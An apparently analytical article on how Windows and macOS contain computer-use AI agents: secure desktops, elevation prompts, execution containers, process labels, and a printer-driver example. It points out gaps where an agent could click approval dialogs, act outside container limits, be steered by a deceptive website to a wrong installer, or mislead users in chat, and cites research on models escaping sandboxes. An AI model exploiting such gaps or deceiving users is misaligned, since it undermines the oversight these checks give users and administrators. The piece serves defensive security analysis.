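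Each session has its own desktops, so the prompt presumably appears on the secure desktop of the agent's session, while the user may be looking at their own desktop. Microsoft says users can monitor the agent's work and take it over, but it doesn't say whether they can take over a secure desktop. If they can't, the prompt has to wait or time out.

An organization can avoid the question of whether approval dialogs resist automated input by configuring Windows to refuse all elevation requests from standard users. Microsoft intends separate agent accounts to let organizations apply different policies to agents and people.

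Microsoft's published principles restrict agents less than the standard accounts they run under. Under the principles, an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it, "including administrative rights". Read literally, this would allow an administrator's agent to be an administrator too. Standard accounts prevent this, but Microsoft could stop using them for agents without breaking the principle.

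### Containers that take away the pointer

In 2026 Microsoft added a more general tool, Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists what an agent may use, and Windows enforces it. Microsoft introduced a preview in June. It began rolling out the first part, called process isolation, in the August 27 update, and announced general availability in October.

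In its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft wrote that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". The agent can't change the policy that the container enforces, so it can't grant itself more access. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent needs to read a server's configuration to update a website. If the agent decides that editing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, the container blocks the edit. OpenAI hasn't documented this kind of independent enforcement for Codex's limit on prompts.

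Process isolation keeps the agent in the user's environment but restricts its access to files, the network and the user interface. Holmwood read the source code that Microsoft published in June and found that a policy can stop a program from injecting input, switching desktops, using the clipboard or working with the windows of programs outside the container. A policy can also block graphical functions completely. Windows creates the program in a paused state and applies these restrictions before the program runs its first instruction.

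Older versions of Windows don't support the restriction on injecting input, and in the June code, the container starts without it on those versions. A policy that forbids synthetic input may therefore not block it on every computer.

A container with these restrictions stops the program inside from clicking any dialog outside, including those that the secure desktop doesn't cover.

That suits an agent that writes code and doesn't need a pointer. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, for example, uses process isolation to contain the code its model generates. An agent couldn't test graphical apps under the same policy.

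For agents that need a desktop, Microsoft offers session isolation, which gives them a separate account and session, much like the agent workspace. But Microsoft said in June that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, with more capabilities to follow. Holmwood also found that an unreleased Windows component, rather than the published code, set the agent account's rights, so the code doesn't show whether these accounts are ordinary standard accounts.

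Developers also choose how much of an agent to put in a container, such as only the code it generates or the whole agent. If the component that moves the pointer runs outside the container, the container's restrictions don't affect its clicks.

Microsoft made few security commitments for the preview. In June, it warned in the project's documentation that nobody should treat any of the container profiles as a security boundary, and that some policies were known to be too permissive. In the October announcement, Microsoft used the term "managed execution boundary", which isn't the term in its servicing criteria and so doesn't by itself commit the company to fixing a bypass.

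Microsoft also plans containers based on small virtual machines, citing research that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. It already offers Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a separate computer in the cloud, for organizations that want more isolation now.

Central management of the containers is still in development. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported on October 9 that policies for managing them through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, would come "soon". Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, reported that by its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft was presenting the containers as a way to govern agents in large organizations.

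### Agent identifiers on process tokens

The August update also added a preview feature for labeling an agent's processes. An authorized component can attach an identifier to a process's access token. Windows protects the identifier and passes it on to any processes the agent starts.

Microsoft documents one use for the identifier. When a labelled process signs in through Web Account Manager, the Windows component that handles sign-in to online accounts, the request includes the identifier, so the online service can tell that an agent is signing in. In October Microsoft said that Windows would soon let Entra, its identity service for organizations, distinguish agents' activity from users', so that an organization could restrict an agent without blocking the employee.

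Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes the related aim of giving security teams a better view of what a coding agent did and which tools and resources it used.

Microsoft documents the identifier as a label for a process and doesn't say that it marks clicks or keystrokes. On Linux, by contrast, the libei library lets the compositor identify the program behind each emulated click. Microsoft also doesn't say that the elevation prompt displays the identifier or that Windows rejects input from labelled processes. It could probably build such a check, since Windows already compares integrity levels when a program injects input.

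The difference matters when an agent works through the user's interface. If the agent starts a program directly, the new process inherits the label. If it clicks a taskbar icon, Explorer starts the program. Because Explorer belongs to the user, the new process would presumably have no label, even though the agent caused it to run.

Running an agent in a separate session makes its actions easier to distinguish from the user's. In the Windows agent workspace, programs that the agent opens by clicking also run under the agent's account. Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) states that Windows attributes everything done in the workspace to the agent's identity.

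### Installing a printer driver

Suppose an administrator buys a printer and asks an agent to install the driver, which the manufacturer offers as a download.

On a Mac, Codex asks for permission to use the browser, then downloads the installer. It asks again before it operates the installer app, then clicks through the first few pages. When macOS requests the administrator's password or fingerprint, Codex has to stop until the user provides it at the Mac. Codex can probably finish the remaining pages afterwards, since its Accessibility permission also covers the installer's window. If the user sent the task from a phone while the Mac was locked, the installation has to wait until they get back.

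When Codex runs an installer on Windows, it has to stop at the elevation prompt, which an administrator can approve with a click on the secure desktop. The installer then runs at high integrity level, and User Interface Privilege Isolation blocks Codex's clicks on the installer's window. The user may therefore have to click "Next" as well, unless Codex's automation component has UI Access.

An agent can download and start an installer in the agent workspace, but Windows should ask for an administrator's password, which the agent doesn't have. The user might be able to take over the workspace and type the password. It's simpler for the agent to save the installer in the user's Downloads folder, so the user can run it in their own session and approve it on a secure desktop that the agent can't reach.

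In each case, the user approves a file that the agent chose. If a deceptive website led the agent to the wrong installer, the prompt will accurately describe the wrong file. A user who has just asked for a driver will probably approve a prompt to install one. The mistake could be serious because some drivers run in the kernel, where they could interfere with the protections for every later prompt.

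Microsoft is raising its requirements for signing drivers and adding many certification tests. These should catch unsafe or unreliable drivers, but they can't show whether a driver is the one the user wanted. Microsoft is also expanding the set of drivers included with Windows so that manufacturers can stop supplying many of their own. If a printer works with one of these included drivers, the agent doesn't need to download a driver or have the user approve an installer.

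### The four questions for agents

On a Mac, the Screen Recording permission probably lets Codex read the system's approval dialogs. OpenAI limits Codex to the apps the user has allowed, but that limit is a rule in the product rather than in macOS. On Windows, an agent running in a separate session can't ordinarily see prompts in the user's session, and the secure desktop hides elevation prompts in the agent's own session.

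An agent that controls a Mac can probably answer a privacy prompt unless the agent's maker has prevented this. On Windows, an agent with ordinary rights can't answer an elevation prompt on the secure desktop. An agent running in the agent workspace would also need an administrator's password, but it can click any ordinary dialog that appears in the workspace.

An agent in the user's session can imitate a prompt as easily as any other program, but it may not need to, because it can mislead the user in conversation. Someone who doesn't understand why a prompt has appeared may well ask the agent, which may repeat an explanation from a malicious web page. Running the agent in a separate session prevents it from drawing on the user's desktop, but the user still reads its messages. The details on the genuine prompt are more reliable than the agent's explanation of them.

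An agent in the user's session has several ways to act without triggering an approval dialog. It may be able to change a setting directly, and it can use websites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI warns that such sites may treat clicks by its Codex agent as the user's own. An agent in its own session doesn't have the user's signed-in browser by default, so it mostly has to work through the files it shares with the user.
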